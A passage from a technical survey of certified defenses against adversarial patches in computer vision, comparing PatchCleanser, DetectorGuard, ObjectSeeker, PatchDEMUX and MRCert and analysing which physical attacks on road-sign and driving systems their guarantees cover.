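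A better way of counting wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "stop" under the first of eight masks and "speed limit" under the other seven. The picture may be a stop sign with a patch under the first mask, where the attacker has changed the other seven labels. It may also be a speed limit sign with a patch under the second mask, where the attacker has changed only the first label. This can happen even if the classifier labeled every masked view of both signs correctly before the attack. Since the eight labels are the same in both cases, any rule that uses only these labels gets one of the signs wrong. Covering each patch position with several masks doesn't remove the ambiguity if there are two positions that no single mask covers.

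PatchCleanser's second round can distinguish the two signs by adding the second mask to the first view. On the speed limit sign, the added mask hides the patch and changes the answer from "stop" to "speed limit", so PatchCleanser discards "stop". On the stop sign, the answer stays "stop".

CertMask's figure may still be a valid result for detection. If it counts the pictures whose one-mask views are all classified correctly, the simple detection proof covers them, provided that the defense raises an alarm when the views disagree instead of taking a vote. The paper's other results fit this reading. Certified accuracy against 3 percent patches falls from 78.6 percent at k = 1 to 74.0 percent at k = 6, as expected if more masks add more views that must all be correct. Repeating the same set of masks six times gives 78.6 percent, the same as using it once. And 75.5 percent is close to the 74.3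 percent that Xiang's team certified for detection with Minority Reports. But the paper doesn't specify what the figure counts, so this reading is an inference.

CertMask's claimed speed advantage over PatchCleanser is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues argue that the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks in CertMask, but with the square of the number of masks in PatchCleanser. However, CertMask needs many more masks, because its masks are smaller and cover each position six times. By the paper's formula, the setting that gave 75.5 percent takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions for a typical clean picture and at most 666 for any picture. Among the masking defenses described here, PatchCleanser with improved training therefore still has the best supported result for certified recovery on ImageNet, at about 62 to 65 percent against 2 percent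 patches.

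## Patch guarantees for object detectors, segmentation and images with several labels

PatchCleanser and the other certified defenses described so far protect one label for the whole picture. Driving software usually has to identify and locate several vehicles, pedestrians and signs in the same picture, so a proof that the picture keeps the label "street" would not help.

A detector has to find objects before they can be cut out and passed to a certified classifier, and a hiding attack defeats that first step. Xiang and Mittal (2021) therefore concentrate on hiding attacks in *DetectorGuard*. They also point out that certified classifiers make too many mistakes to search a picture on their own. A classifier that examined 50 areas of a clean picture and got 95 percent right would make two or three errors.

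Researchers have instead proved guarantees about individual objects, pixels or labels, which hold whatever patch of a given size the attacker uses. In object detection, some proofs guarantee that a particular object still gets a box, and others guarantee only that it either gets a box or sets off an alarm. In segmentation, a certified pixel keeps its class, such as "road". In images with several labels, a certified label stays on or off the list of things in the picture. The same picture can contain some objects, pixels or labels that have a certificate and some that don't. The usual score for detectors is certified recall, the share of all objects in the test pictures for which the proof succeeds.

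None of these statements requires the defense to locate the patch. Locating patches more accurately also does not reliably mean better protection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that, of the defenses it tested, NAPGuard located patches most accurately but NutNet protected the detectors best.

### An alarm when a detector and a checker disagree

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, alongside a checker that marks the locations of objects of any kind. Like PatchGuard, the checker uses a network with small receptive fields. It turns a 416 by 416 pixel image into a 48 by 48 grid of local scores, each based on an area 33 pixels wide, and sets negative scores to zero. It then slides an 8 by 8 window across the grid, combines the scores inside it for each label, and adds the result to that label's total at every point in the window. The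 checker marks a point if its total for any object label is above a threshold.

DetectorGuard next erases all the marks inside the detector's boxes. If a dense cluster of marks remains, it raises an alarm, because the detector has probably missed something. If the detector draws a box where there are no marks, DetectorGuard keeps the box, because the checker misses many real objects. This is why the defense loses so little accuracy on clean pictures.

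To hide an object without an alarm, the attacker has to fool the checker as well as the detector. Since no score can fall below zero, a patch does the most damage to the marks by setting every score it reaches to zero. Certification tests this worst case at every patch position. If a cluster of marks always remains inside the object's true box, the object is certified, because only a box that covers part of the object can prevent the alarm.

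That box doesn't need to have the right label or fit the object. A patch that made the detector draw one "bus" box around the whole street would erase every mark, and each certified pedestrian inside the box would count as found.

Xiang and Mittal tested the defense on PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with 20 kinds of object. The defense lowered YOLOv4's average precision from 92.9 to 92.4 percent and raised a false alarm on 4 percent of clean pictures. Against a 32 by 32 patch, which covers 0.6 percent of the picture, certified recall was 24.6 percent when the patch was far from the object, 18.6 percent when it was near, and 7.5 percent when it was on the object. With a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean pictures, these figures rose only to 28.6, 20.7 and 8.3 percent, so the checker is the main limit on certified recall.

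### Cutting the picture along lines

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, don't use the checker. They draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, they blank out one side and run an ordinary detector on the rest, then do the same for the other side. This gives 120 cut pictures, and they also run the detector on the uncut one.

If a patch is on a wall to the right of a pedestrian, cutting the picture along a vertical line between them leaves a piece that contains the whole pedestrian and none of the patch. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, no line can separate them. A horizontal cut above the patch leaves the head, and one below it leaves the legs, so the detector has to recognize a person from one of these parts. The lines work for a patch of any size or shape, whereas PatchCleanser's masks need an upper limit on the size in advance.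 The patch size matters only for calculating which objects have a certificate.

The detector finds most objects many times, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit this step. It drops a box found in a cut picture if a box with the same label from the uncut picture covers more than 60 percent of it. It then groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with one box that contains them all.

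Suppose a pedestrian's true box has an area of 4,000 pixels. In a cut picture without the patch, the detector draws a "person" box of 3,000 pixels, 300 of which lie outside the true box. The attacker may create a false box in the uncut picture to get this one dropped, but the false box must also have the label "person" and cover more than 1,800 of the 3,000 pixels. At most 300 of those are outside the true box, so the false box itself covers more than 1,500 pixels of the true one. In general, the share of the object that the final output covers is more than

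(0.6·m − o) / g

where m is the area of the box from the cut picture, o is the part of it outside the true box, and g is the area of the true box. Grouping can only increase the share. An object has a certificate if, for every patch position, some cut picture without the patch yields a box for which this number is above zero.

The table compares the two defenses, both using the detector YOLOR, against a square patch covering 1 percent of the picture. COCO contains photographs of 80 kinds of everyday object, and KITTI contains driving scenes with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. "Far" means more than a tenth of the picture's width and height away, and "on" means at least part of the patch is inside the object's box.

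| Pictures | Defense | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, defended | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, near | Certified recall, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 94.3% | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 70.3% | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
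| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.2% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 93.2% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker's advantage is larger than the table shows, because it also guarantees the label and never raises an alarm. But the last column matters most for stickers on signs and patterns on clothing. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall is the same for a patch in any position as for a patch on the object. On the driving scenes, therefore, only about one object in ten has a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the position.

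Small objects are part of the reason. About 45 percent of the objects in KITTI are smaller than 0.6 percent of the picture, so a 1 percent patch can cover many of them completely, and no defense could then find them. For patches that don't touch the object, certified recall on VOC barely changed when the patch grew from 1 to 10 percent of the picture.

The table also uses a lenient standard, which counts an object as found if a box with the right label covers any part of it. Certified recall on KITTI can therefore reach 82.3 percent, even though the detector was set to find only 80 percent of the objects under the usual rule, which requires an overlap of more than one half. Averaged over standards that range from covering any part of the object to covering all of it, certified recall on VOC is 34.5 percent for far patches, 25.7 percent for near ones and 4.35 percent for patches on the object.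 A variant of ObjectSeeker can guarantee the usual overlap for 48.3 percent of VOC objects, but only against far patches.

Running the detector 121 times per picture is slow. With ten lines in each direction, smaller pictures and eight graphics processors, ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per picture, fast enough for 25 frames a second. Certified recall against far patches was still 58.4 percent.

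Both guarantees apply to one image at a time. Xiang and Mittal left video to future work. They expected that information from several frames could make detection more robust, and that checking only some frames would reduce computation and false alarms.

### Objects that are not there

Neither defense offers a guarantee against appearing attacks. DetectorGuard keeps any box that its checker doesn't support, so a false pedestrian stays in the output. ObjectSeeker may make these attacks easier, because it collects boxes from all 121 pictures and a false box in any one of them can survive the removal of duplicates.

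Xiang and Mittal suggest cutting out each detected box and passing it to a robust classifier, which can reject the box as background. This should work when the patch fills only a small part of the false box, but they give no proof. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may accept it under a wrong label. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label and the detector has at least located it, but a car could still brake for a printed pedestrian.

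### A class for every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "road", "building" or "person". Masking causes a new problem here, because the network also has to label the pixels under the mask. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) solve this with demasked smoothing, introduced in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. A separate network fills in the masked pixels before segmentation, using only the visible pixels, so a fully masked patch can't influence the result. The method works with any segmentation network.

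For certified recovery, the segmentation method divides the picture into vertical strips as wide as the patch and makes five views of it. One view shows strips 1, 6, 11 and so on, the next shows strips 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each strip appears in exactly one view. A patch can overlap at most two neighboring strips, so it can affect at most two views. The method fills in the hidden strips, the segmentation network labels each view, and every pixel gets its most common class across the five. If all five views of the clean picture label a pixel "road", at least three will still do so after an attack, so the pixel keeps that label.

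However, each view shows only a fifth of the picture. If the picture is square and the patch covers 0.5 percent of it, each view consists of three narrow strips, and the filling-in network has to generate the rest.

Certified detection hides much less of the picture, only one strip per view. The strips are chosen so that every possible patch is completely hidden in at least one view. The defense returns the ordinary segmentation of the whole picture and raises an alarm for each pixel whose class in any view differs from that segmentation. The proof applies the argument for detection with whole-picture labels to each pixel separately.

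The table gives results for the segmentation network BEiT-B on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes. Mean overlap is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, averaged over the classes. Recall is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly, and the table reports its certified version, also averaged over the classes. Large classes are those that fill more than a fifth of the pictures they appear in, such as road, building and sky.

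| Guarantee | Patch | Mean overlap, clean | Pixels certified and correct | Certified recall, all classes | Certified recall, large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 57.3% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 41.3% |

Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, but it raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the pixels the network labels correctly. Recovery cuts the mean overlap by more than half even without an attack, which is probably too much for most uses.

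The share of certified pixels overstates how well both guarantees protect a driving system. A street picture may be mostly road, buildings and sky, so 60 percent of its pixels can be certified with none of them on a pedestrian. Recall averaged over the classes is a better guide, and it is much lower. Yatsura and colleagues couldn't certify the mean overlap, because that score also depends on how many pixels the network wrongly assigns to each class, and an attacker might give an uncertified pixel any class.

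### One yes-or-no question per label

A multi-label classifier lists what is in a picture without locating it. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a car?", and protects each answer with a single-label defense. The defense used is PatchCleanser, which masks the picture in two rounds. Each run of the network on a masked picture gives all the answers, so 80 labels take little more time than one.

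Suppose a street scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and PatchCleanser certifies the prediction that a car is present but not the predictions for the other two. The basic guarantee then ensures that at least one of the three labels is still predicted despite a patch, which is a certified recall of 33 percent.

But the failed proofs also show which patch positions are dangerous. Suppose they are as follows.

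| Position of the patch | Car | Pedestrian | Traffic light | Labels the attacker may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | safe | at risk | safe | 1 |
| Upper right | safe | safe | at risk | 1 |
| Anywhere else | safe | safe | safe | 0 |

A single patch can't be in both corners, so the attacker can remove at most one label, and certified recall rises to 67 percent. But the operator can't tell from the guarantee which label besides "car" will survive, so the improvement doesn't help a driving system that has to detect the pedestrian.

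Unlike the two detector defenses, PatchDEMUX also limits false reports. If its "no" for "bus" is certified, no patch of the stated size can add "bus" to the reported labels. Suppose instead that "bus" is the only absent label whose "no" is not certified. The attacker can then add at most one false label to at least two true ones, so the certified precision, the guaranteed minimum share of reported labels that are correct, is two thirds.

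Against patches covering 2 percent of the picture, Jacob and colleagues report the following average precision, calculated for labels instead of boxes.

| Pictures | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

On COCO, taking the patch's position into account raised the certified figure of 41.8 percent by about three points. At a certified recall of 50 percent, certified precision was 56 percent.

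The list of labels leaves out much of the information a car needs, such as the number of pedestrians. If a picture shows two pedestrians and a patch hides one of them, the label "pedestrian" is still correct and the certificate remains valid.

### Comparing these scores with classification accuracy

PatchCleanser certifies about 62 percent of ImageNet pictures against a 2 percent patch in any position, while ObjectSeeker certifies 18 percent of VOC objects against a 1 percent patch. An ImageNet classifier only has to name one object, which is usually large, while a detector also has to find the small ones in the background, so the lower figure does not mean that ObjectSeeker is a much worse defense. In COCO, 47 percent of objects are smaller than a 1 percent patch.

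The scores also count different things. Certified accuracy counts pictures, certified recall counts objects or labels, and the segmentation score counts pixels. If each picture contains five objects and the proof succeeds for four of the five, certified recall is 80 percent, but every picture still has an object without a guarantee. Average precision isn't a share of pictures, so PatchDEMUX's 44.9 percent on COCO doesn't mean that 44.9 percent of the pictures are safe.

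Pixel-norm certificates also exist for all three tasks, mostly through forms of randomized smoothing. According to Xiang and Mittal, the version for detectors lowers clean average precision on COCO by more than 10 points, while DetectorGuard lowers it by less than one point.

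## Which physical attacks a patch certificate covers

A patch certificate holds only against an attacker who satisfies the assumptions of its patch model. Lyu and colleagues state the usual ones: the patch is one solid rectangle, the defender knows its size but not its position, and every pixel outside it keeps its value. A real sticker, shadow or lens film can violate any of these assumptions.

The threat model does not restrict what the patch looks like, which helps against real objects. Faded ink, glare on the sticker and an odd viewing angle only change the values inside the patch, and the proof covers every possible value there. The defender can therefore ignore the pattern, even though the attacker has to find one that works in many views.

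The other rules fit published attacks less well. Of the 19 attacks on road signs that Pavlitska and colleagues list, only one uses a single square patch. Six alter the whole sign, and others use stickers, shadows, raindrops or a patch on the camera lens.

### Size

Most tests of patch certificates use patches covering 1 to 3 percent of the image, and Zhou and colleagues used 2 percent for road signs. The eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition cover 6.5 percent.

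For a sign, the percentage depends on which picture the defense receives. Suppose a sticker covers 10 percent of a square sign that is 75 centimeters wide. The sign directly faces a camera that takes pictures of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. The sign's width in pixels is then about 1,247 divided by its distance from the camera in meters.

| Distance | Width of sign | Sticker's share of full picture | Sticker's share of cropped sign |
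|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 0.008% | 10% |
| 15 m | 83 pixels | 0.033% | 10% |
| 5 m | 249 pixels | 0.30% | 10% |

As the camera moves from 30 meters away to 5, the sign appears six times as wide, so the sticker's share of the whole picture grows 36-fold. That share stays below 1 percent until the camera is less than 3 meters away. Until then, a detector's certificate for 1 percent patches covers a sticker of this size. But the sticker is on the object itself, and ObjectSeeker certified only about one object in ten in driving scenes against patches placed there.

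If a sticker covers 10 percent of a sign, a classifier that receives the cropped sign has to withstand a 10 percent patch at every distance. A looser crop lowers the percentage without making the task easier. If the crop is twice as wide and twice as tall as the sign, the sticker covers only 2.5 percent of the crop but still hides the same part of the sign.

The defender can also assume a larger patch, about 71 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 crop. PatchCleanser's results with large masks suggest that certifying against a patch this size is possible, but far fewer images get a certificate.

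### Number and shape

Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can cover only a small part of an object, but can choose the shape and position. Eyeglass frames, for example, run across the face. If they are 150 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall in a 224-pixel-wide picture, the smallest rectangle around them covers 18 percent of the picture, almost three times the area of the frames.

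Separate stickers make the difference larger. Suppose an attacker puts one strip above the word on a stop sign and another below it. Each is 112 pixels wide and 22 tall, with 120 pixels between them. Together they cover 10 percent of a 224 by 224 crop, but a single rectangular mask that hides both must cover at least 37 percent of it, including the whole word.

A defense built for two patches can mask each strip separately, but current ones can certify pictures only against small patches. Zhou and colleagues found that two earlier defenses, PatchCURE and a voting method called VOT, couldn't certify any 224 by 224 picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. A 48 by 48 patch has slightly less area than one of the strips. Column voting certificates, however, also cover any number of stickers stacked inside a strip as wide as the assumed patch.

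An attacker can also choose a patch shape that doesn't fit in a small rectangle. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, fit patches to the rim of a sign because drivers look mainly at the symbol in the middle. They report success rates of up to 90 percent, and printed versions worked from various distances and angles. If such a patch runs all the way around the rim, the smallest rectangle containing it covers the whole sign.

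A defender who expected a rim-shaped patch could mask only the rim and leave the symbol visible. Such a patch might be easier to certify against than a sticker in the middle. But the certificate would cover only rim patches, and an attacker who knew this could choose another shape.

### Changes outside the patch

In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) sort physical attacks by whether they act on the object, on the camera or in the space between them. Attacks on the camera or on the light reaching it can change far more of the picture than a sticker does.

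Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked the two small sign classifiers from the stop-sign experiments with triangular shadows. Their program moves the corners of a simulated triangle until the network misreads the sign. It needs the network's confidence scores but no knowledge of its workings. In a collection of real photographs, shadows left about 43 percent of the lightness on average. Simulated shadows of this strength fooled the two networks on 98.23 and 90.47 percent of test pictures, excluding pictures that were already dark. Fainter shadows, which left 70 percent of the lightness, still succeeded on 73 and 67 percent. When the team cast real shadows on signs and moved a camera toward them, the network was wrong more than 95 percent of the time.

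A light grey of 171 on the 0-to-255 scale drops to about 71 in a shadow of average strength, so shadows are far outside what current pixel-norm certificates cover. A patch certificate covers a shadow that fits inside the assumed rectangle, where pixel values can be anything, but not one that falls across most of the sign.

The same reasoning applies to light that people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that uses a near-infrared display, whose moving lights blend into a picture that the attacker can change by remote control. The attack had high success rates in tests on two signs and 12 models, at distances of up to 20 meters. A patch certificate covers the display as it would a printed sticker, provided that the display's light affects only pixels inside the assumed rectangle. The paper also proposes a simpler defense, a filter that keeps near-infrared light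 out of the camera.

Attacks on the lens are harder for a patch certificate to cover. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly transparent sticker over a camera lens and made ImageNet classifiers return a chosen false label 49.6 percent of the time. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also describes a colored film between the lens and the object, and lens stickers that imitate raindrops.

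If a film tints the whole picture, every masked view still contains the tint, so the mask-based proof fails. Current pixel-norm certificates cover only very faint tints, of about two brightness steps.

The proof for masks requires the patched picture and the clean one to be identical outside the patch, but camera noise makes any two photographs of the same scene differ. The certificate therefore applies only to the picture the camera would have taken at the same moment, with the same noise, if the patch had been absent. A photograph taken a moment later needs its own certificate.

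A patch can also change the pixels around it through the camera. A bright sticker may cause automatic exposure to darken the whole picture. JPEG compression works on small blocks of pixels, so a patch can alter the rest of any block it touches. A mask with a wider margin can cover the compression effect, but not the change in exposure.

### Signs without enough evidence left

Speed limit signs for 30 and 50 differ only in their digits. If a patch hides the digits completely, the two signs can produce identical pictures, so any classifier must get one of them wrong. Yatsura and colleagues make the same point about small objects in a street scene, which even a person couldn't identify once a patch covers them. No recovery certificate can cover such a patch. Certified detection is still possible in principle, because the defense can raise an alarm for both pictures.

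Mask-based defenses have this problem even when the patch is much too small to hide the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 cropped German signs with patches covering 2.4 percent of the crop. The patch was 5 pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide image, but the masks were 9 pixels wide. A small network with ordinary training had an error rate of about 3 percent with one mask near the edge and 50 to 59 percent with one over the center. The defense certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

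The paper's remedy is to train the network on pictures with two of the defense's own masks applied, choosing the central ones more often.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Patched, no defense | Patched, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
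| ResNet-50 | with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Clean accuracy here is measured with the defense applied. With ordinary training, the defense slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs, because the network misread many of the masked views. The last two columns come from a fairly weak attack, which placed each patch at random and was not adapted to the defense. The certified figures hold for any attack with a patch of that size. But all the patches were digital and much smaller than a sticker covering a tenth of the sign.

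### Certifying a picture that may already have a patch

These benchmarks start from clean images with known labels. A deployed camera may capture an image that already contains a patch, and the operator then has neither the clean version nor the correct label.

Yatsura and colleagues found a way around this for certified recovery. If a patched picture differs from the clean one only inside the patch, then placing another patch over the same area could restore the clean picture. So if the defense can prove that the camera's picture would keep its label under any single patch, the clean picture must have the same label. The operator then knows that no patch has changed the label, although the defense may mislabel both pictures.

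This argument doesn't work for certified detection, which compares the defense's behavior on the clean picture with its behavior on the patched one, because the operator has only one of the two pictures.

To measure how often a patched picture would get such a certificate, the team tests clean pictures against two patches, the attacker's and the hypothetical one in the proof. In their segmentation method, two patches can affect four of the masked views instead of two, so the method needs nine views instead of five, and each view shows less of the picture. Even with patches each covering only 0.1 percent of the picture, it certified 42.0 percent of pixels, compared with 46.2 percent for a single 0.5 percent patch under the usual test.

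A more basic problem is that PatchCleanser's certificate requires the network to give the right label under every pair of masks, and the right label for a camera picture is unknown. The natural substitute is the network's answer for the unmasked picture. In their paper on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues prove that with this substitute, PatchCleanser can never certify a patched picture that fools the network if the clean picture had a certificate.

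Suppose a clean stop sign has a certificate, and a patch makes the network label the unmasked picture "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch, so the view under it is the same as for the clean sign and is labeled "stop". A certificate for the patched picture would require every view to be labeled "speed limit", so the picture can't be certified. PatchCleanser still returns "stop", but the operator can't tell this answer from one without a guarantee. Using more masks at once doesn't help, because the same view is still labeled "stop".

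MRCert avoids this by comparing masked views with each other as well as with the whole picture. It goes through these steps in order:

1. If every two-mask view has the same label as the unmasked picture, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a one-mask view that keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a two-mask view that keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
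4. If none of these succeeds, return the label of the unmasked picture.

On the patched stop sign, step 2 finds the view that hides the patch, as long as the network still recognizes the sign with two more masks added. MRCert also certifies the label if that view keeps it under any three further masks. The third mask is needed because the certificate must hold for every picture that differs from the camera's by one patch, and some of those pictures contain two patches. When step 1 returns the label, MRCert certifies it only if every three-mask view has that label.

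If the network labels a clean picture correctly under every combination of four masks, any version of that picture with one patch added gets the right label and a certificate. The last column of the next table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that meet this condition, or the equivalent one for VOT, which votes over small parts of the picture.

| Defense | Side of patch | Clean accuracy | Certified | Patched versions also certified |
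|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

A 16-pixel patch covers 0.5 percent of the picture. For the more common 2 percent patch, PatchCURE reaches 53.4 percent certified accuracy by the ordinary measure, but if the attack happens before the camera takes the picture, MRCert is guaranteed to certify only 15.6 percent of pictures. An operator who wants to act differently on guaranteed answers needs the lower figure, while one who only wants the right label can use the higher one.

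Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network got every picture wrong. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2 percent but certified none of them. MRCert was right less often, on 49.0 percent, but certified 24.8 percent. Running MRCert's certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about two and a half seconds per picture.

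### The same question for pixel norms

An attacker who makes small changes to the whole picture poses the same problem. Suppose the attacker can change a picture by up to 1 in L2. If the picture from the camera has a certified radius of 1, it must have the same label as the clean picture, which lies within that distance. But the clean picture needs a certified radius of 2 to ensure that every attacked version has a radius of 1, as Yatsura and colleagues note in a more general form. In the best recent smoothing results on ImageNet, requiring a radius of 2 instead of 1 lowers certified accuracy from 64 to 40 percent.

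The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker exceeds the limit. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made smooth changes that look like uneven lighting but are much larger than the certified radius. They adjusted each change until the classifier gave the noisy copies used in randomized smoothing the same wrong label. The altered picture then received a valid certificate for that label.

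On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. On ImageNet with the same noise, they had a smaller average radius than natural pictures, 0.38 compared with 0.61, though that test used only ten false labels. A large radius is therefore poor evidence that a picture is clean.

Patch certificates for camera pictures have the same weakness. If a patch is too large for any pair of masks to hide, the attacker may be able to get every masked view classified as "speed limit", and the defense would then certify the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that each picture is either clean or has a patch within the stated size.

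Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) uses certified radii to guide the search for small harmful changes, and the median change it finds is more than 10 percent smaller than those found by similar attacks. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Certificates for rotation and camera movement

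A slight rotation can change an image by far more than a certified L2 radius, even though it adds nothing to the scene. But the angle alone describes the whole change, so a different kind of proof is possible.

Brightness is the simplest example. A smoothed classifier can add one random amount to every value in the picture, instead of separate noise to each. Adding a fixed amount and then a random one is the same as adding their sum, so the proof for randomized smoothing applies to this single number, as long as no value goes past black or white. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified range is 0.128, or about 33 brightness steps in either direction. On a 224 by 224 color picture, a change of 0.128 in every value has an L2 size of about 50.

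Rotating a digital picture blends neighboring pixels, so turning it by 3 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same picture as turning it by 8. One solution is to certify many closely spaced angles and use pixel-norm certificates to cover the angles between them. Suppose the picture changes by at most 20 in L2 per degree, and each tested angle has a certified radius of 1. Testing every tenth of a degree is then enough, because no angle is more than a twentieth of a degree from a tested one. Covering 10 degrees in each direction takes 201 certificates. Small pixel-norm radii can therefore help certify a much larger physical change.

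Six numbers describe a camera's movement, three for position and three for orientation. Testing 200 values of each in every combination would take 64 trillion certificates, so this approach is practical for only one or two kinds of movement at a time. A moving camera also reveals background that the original photograph doesn't contain, so the proof needs a 3D model of the scene.

A renderer could extend interval bounds to patterns on curved objects. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, each pixel in a picture of the turtle described earlier is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, as in a network layer, so the same bounds give its range. From these ranges, a verifier could prove that no pattern on a chosen part of the shell changes the label in that pose. It would have to repeat the proof for small ranges of poses, and the result would apply to the computer model, which may differ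 from a real turtle photographed by a real camera. *AdvScene*, which varies the view of one fixed patch in a reconstructed scene, avoids the need for such proofs by testing, so its results apply only to the patches and views it tries.

### Patches combined with faint changes

An attacker might add a sticker while noise or a faint tint changes the rest of the picture. Interval bounds can cover both changes. The pixels under the patch range from black to white as before, and each pixel outside it can vary by up to ε in either direction. These wider ranges loosen the bounds, which were already too loose for large pictures.

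PatchCleanser's proof can also be extended to cover faint changes outside the patch. With these changes, a view that hides the patch differs slightly from the masked clean picture. If the network has a pixel-norm certificate for the clean picture under every pair of masks, all the views that hide the patch still get the right label, and the rest of the proof works as before.

This takes up to 666 pixel-norm certificates per picture. At the speed given earlier for randomized smoothing, 1,500 hours for 50,000 pictures, one picture would take about 20 hours. Each certificate also has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the 666 is wrong could be as high as 67 percent, and each would need to meet a stricter standard. The network would also have to recognize pictures that are both noisy and partly hidden.

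### Attacks and guarantees compared

The table applies the two main kinds of certificate to a 224 by 224 color picture. The pixel-norm certificate has an L2 radius of 3, and the patch certificate is for one 32 by 32 square. "Covered" means the certificate rules out the attack on any picture it certifies.

| Attack or change | Pixel-norm certificate | Patch certificate |
|---|---|---|
| One sticker on up to 2% of the picture | Not covered: the change is too large | Covered if it fits inside the square |
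| Sticker on 10% of a cropped sign | Not covered: the change is too large | Not covered: it is bigger than the square |
| Eyeglass frames | Not covered: the change is too large | Not covered: they are too wide |
| Several separate stickers | Not covered: the change is too large | Partly covered: only if one square contains them all |
| Patch around the rim of a sign | Not covered: a strong pattern exceeds the radius | Not covered: it surrounds the whole sign |
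| Patterned shirt and trousers | Not covered: the change is too large | Not covered: they cover most of the person |
| 3D-printed turtle | Not covered: the color changes are too strong | Not covered: the pattern covers the whole object |
| Shadow on a sign | Not covered: it darkens pixels too much | Partly covered: only if it fits inside the square |
| Near-infrared display | Not covered: a strong pattern exceeds the radius | Partly covered: only if its light stays inside the square |
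| Colored film over the lens | Partly covered: only tints of about two brightness steps | Not covered: it changes the whole picture |
| Camera noise that differs between photographs | Partly covered: only about two steps per value | Not covered: it changes pixels everywhere |
| Rotation or camera movement | Partly covered: only extremely small movements | Not covered: pixels change everywhere |
| Bag over the sign | Not covered: the change is too large | Not covered: none of the sign remains visible |

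## From a wrong label to a wrong action in a vehicle

Patch certificates and most of the attacks described so far concern single pictures. A car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches, and its software combines the results before displaying the sign or braking. A sticker may therefore fool the detector in most pictures without affecting the car, or fool it only briefly and still make the car brake.

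### Published stickers on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Each car reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. Of the four cars, labeled C1 to C4, C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limit signs, and C2 reads both, giving five combinations of car and sign type.

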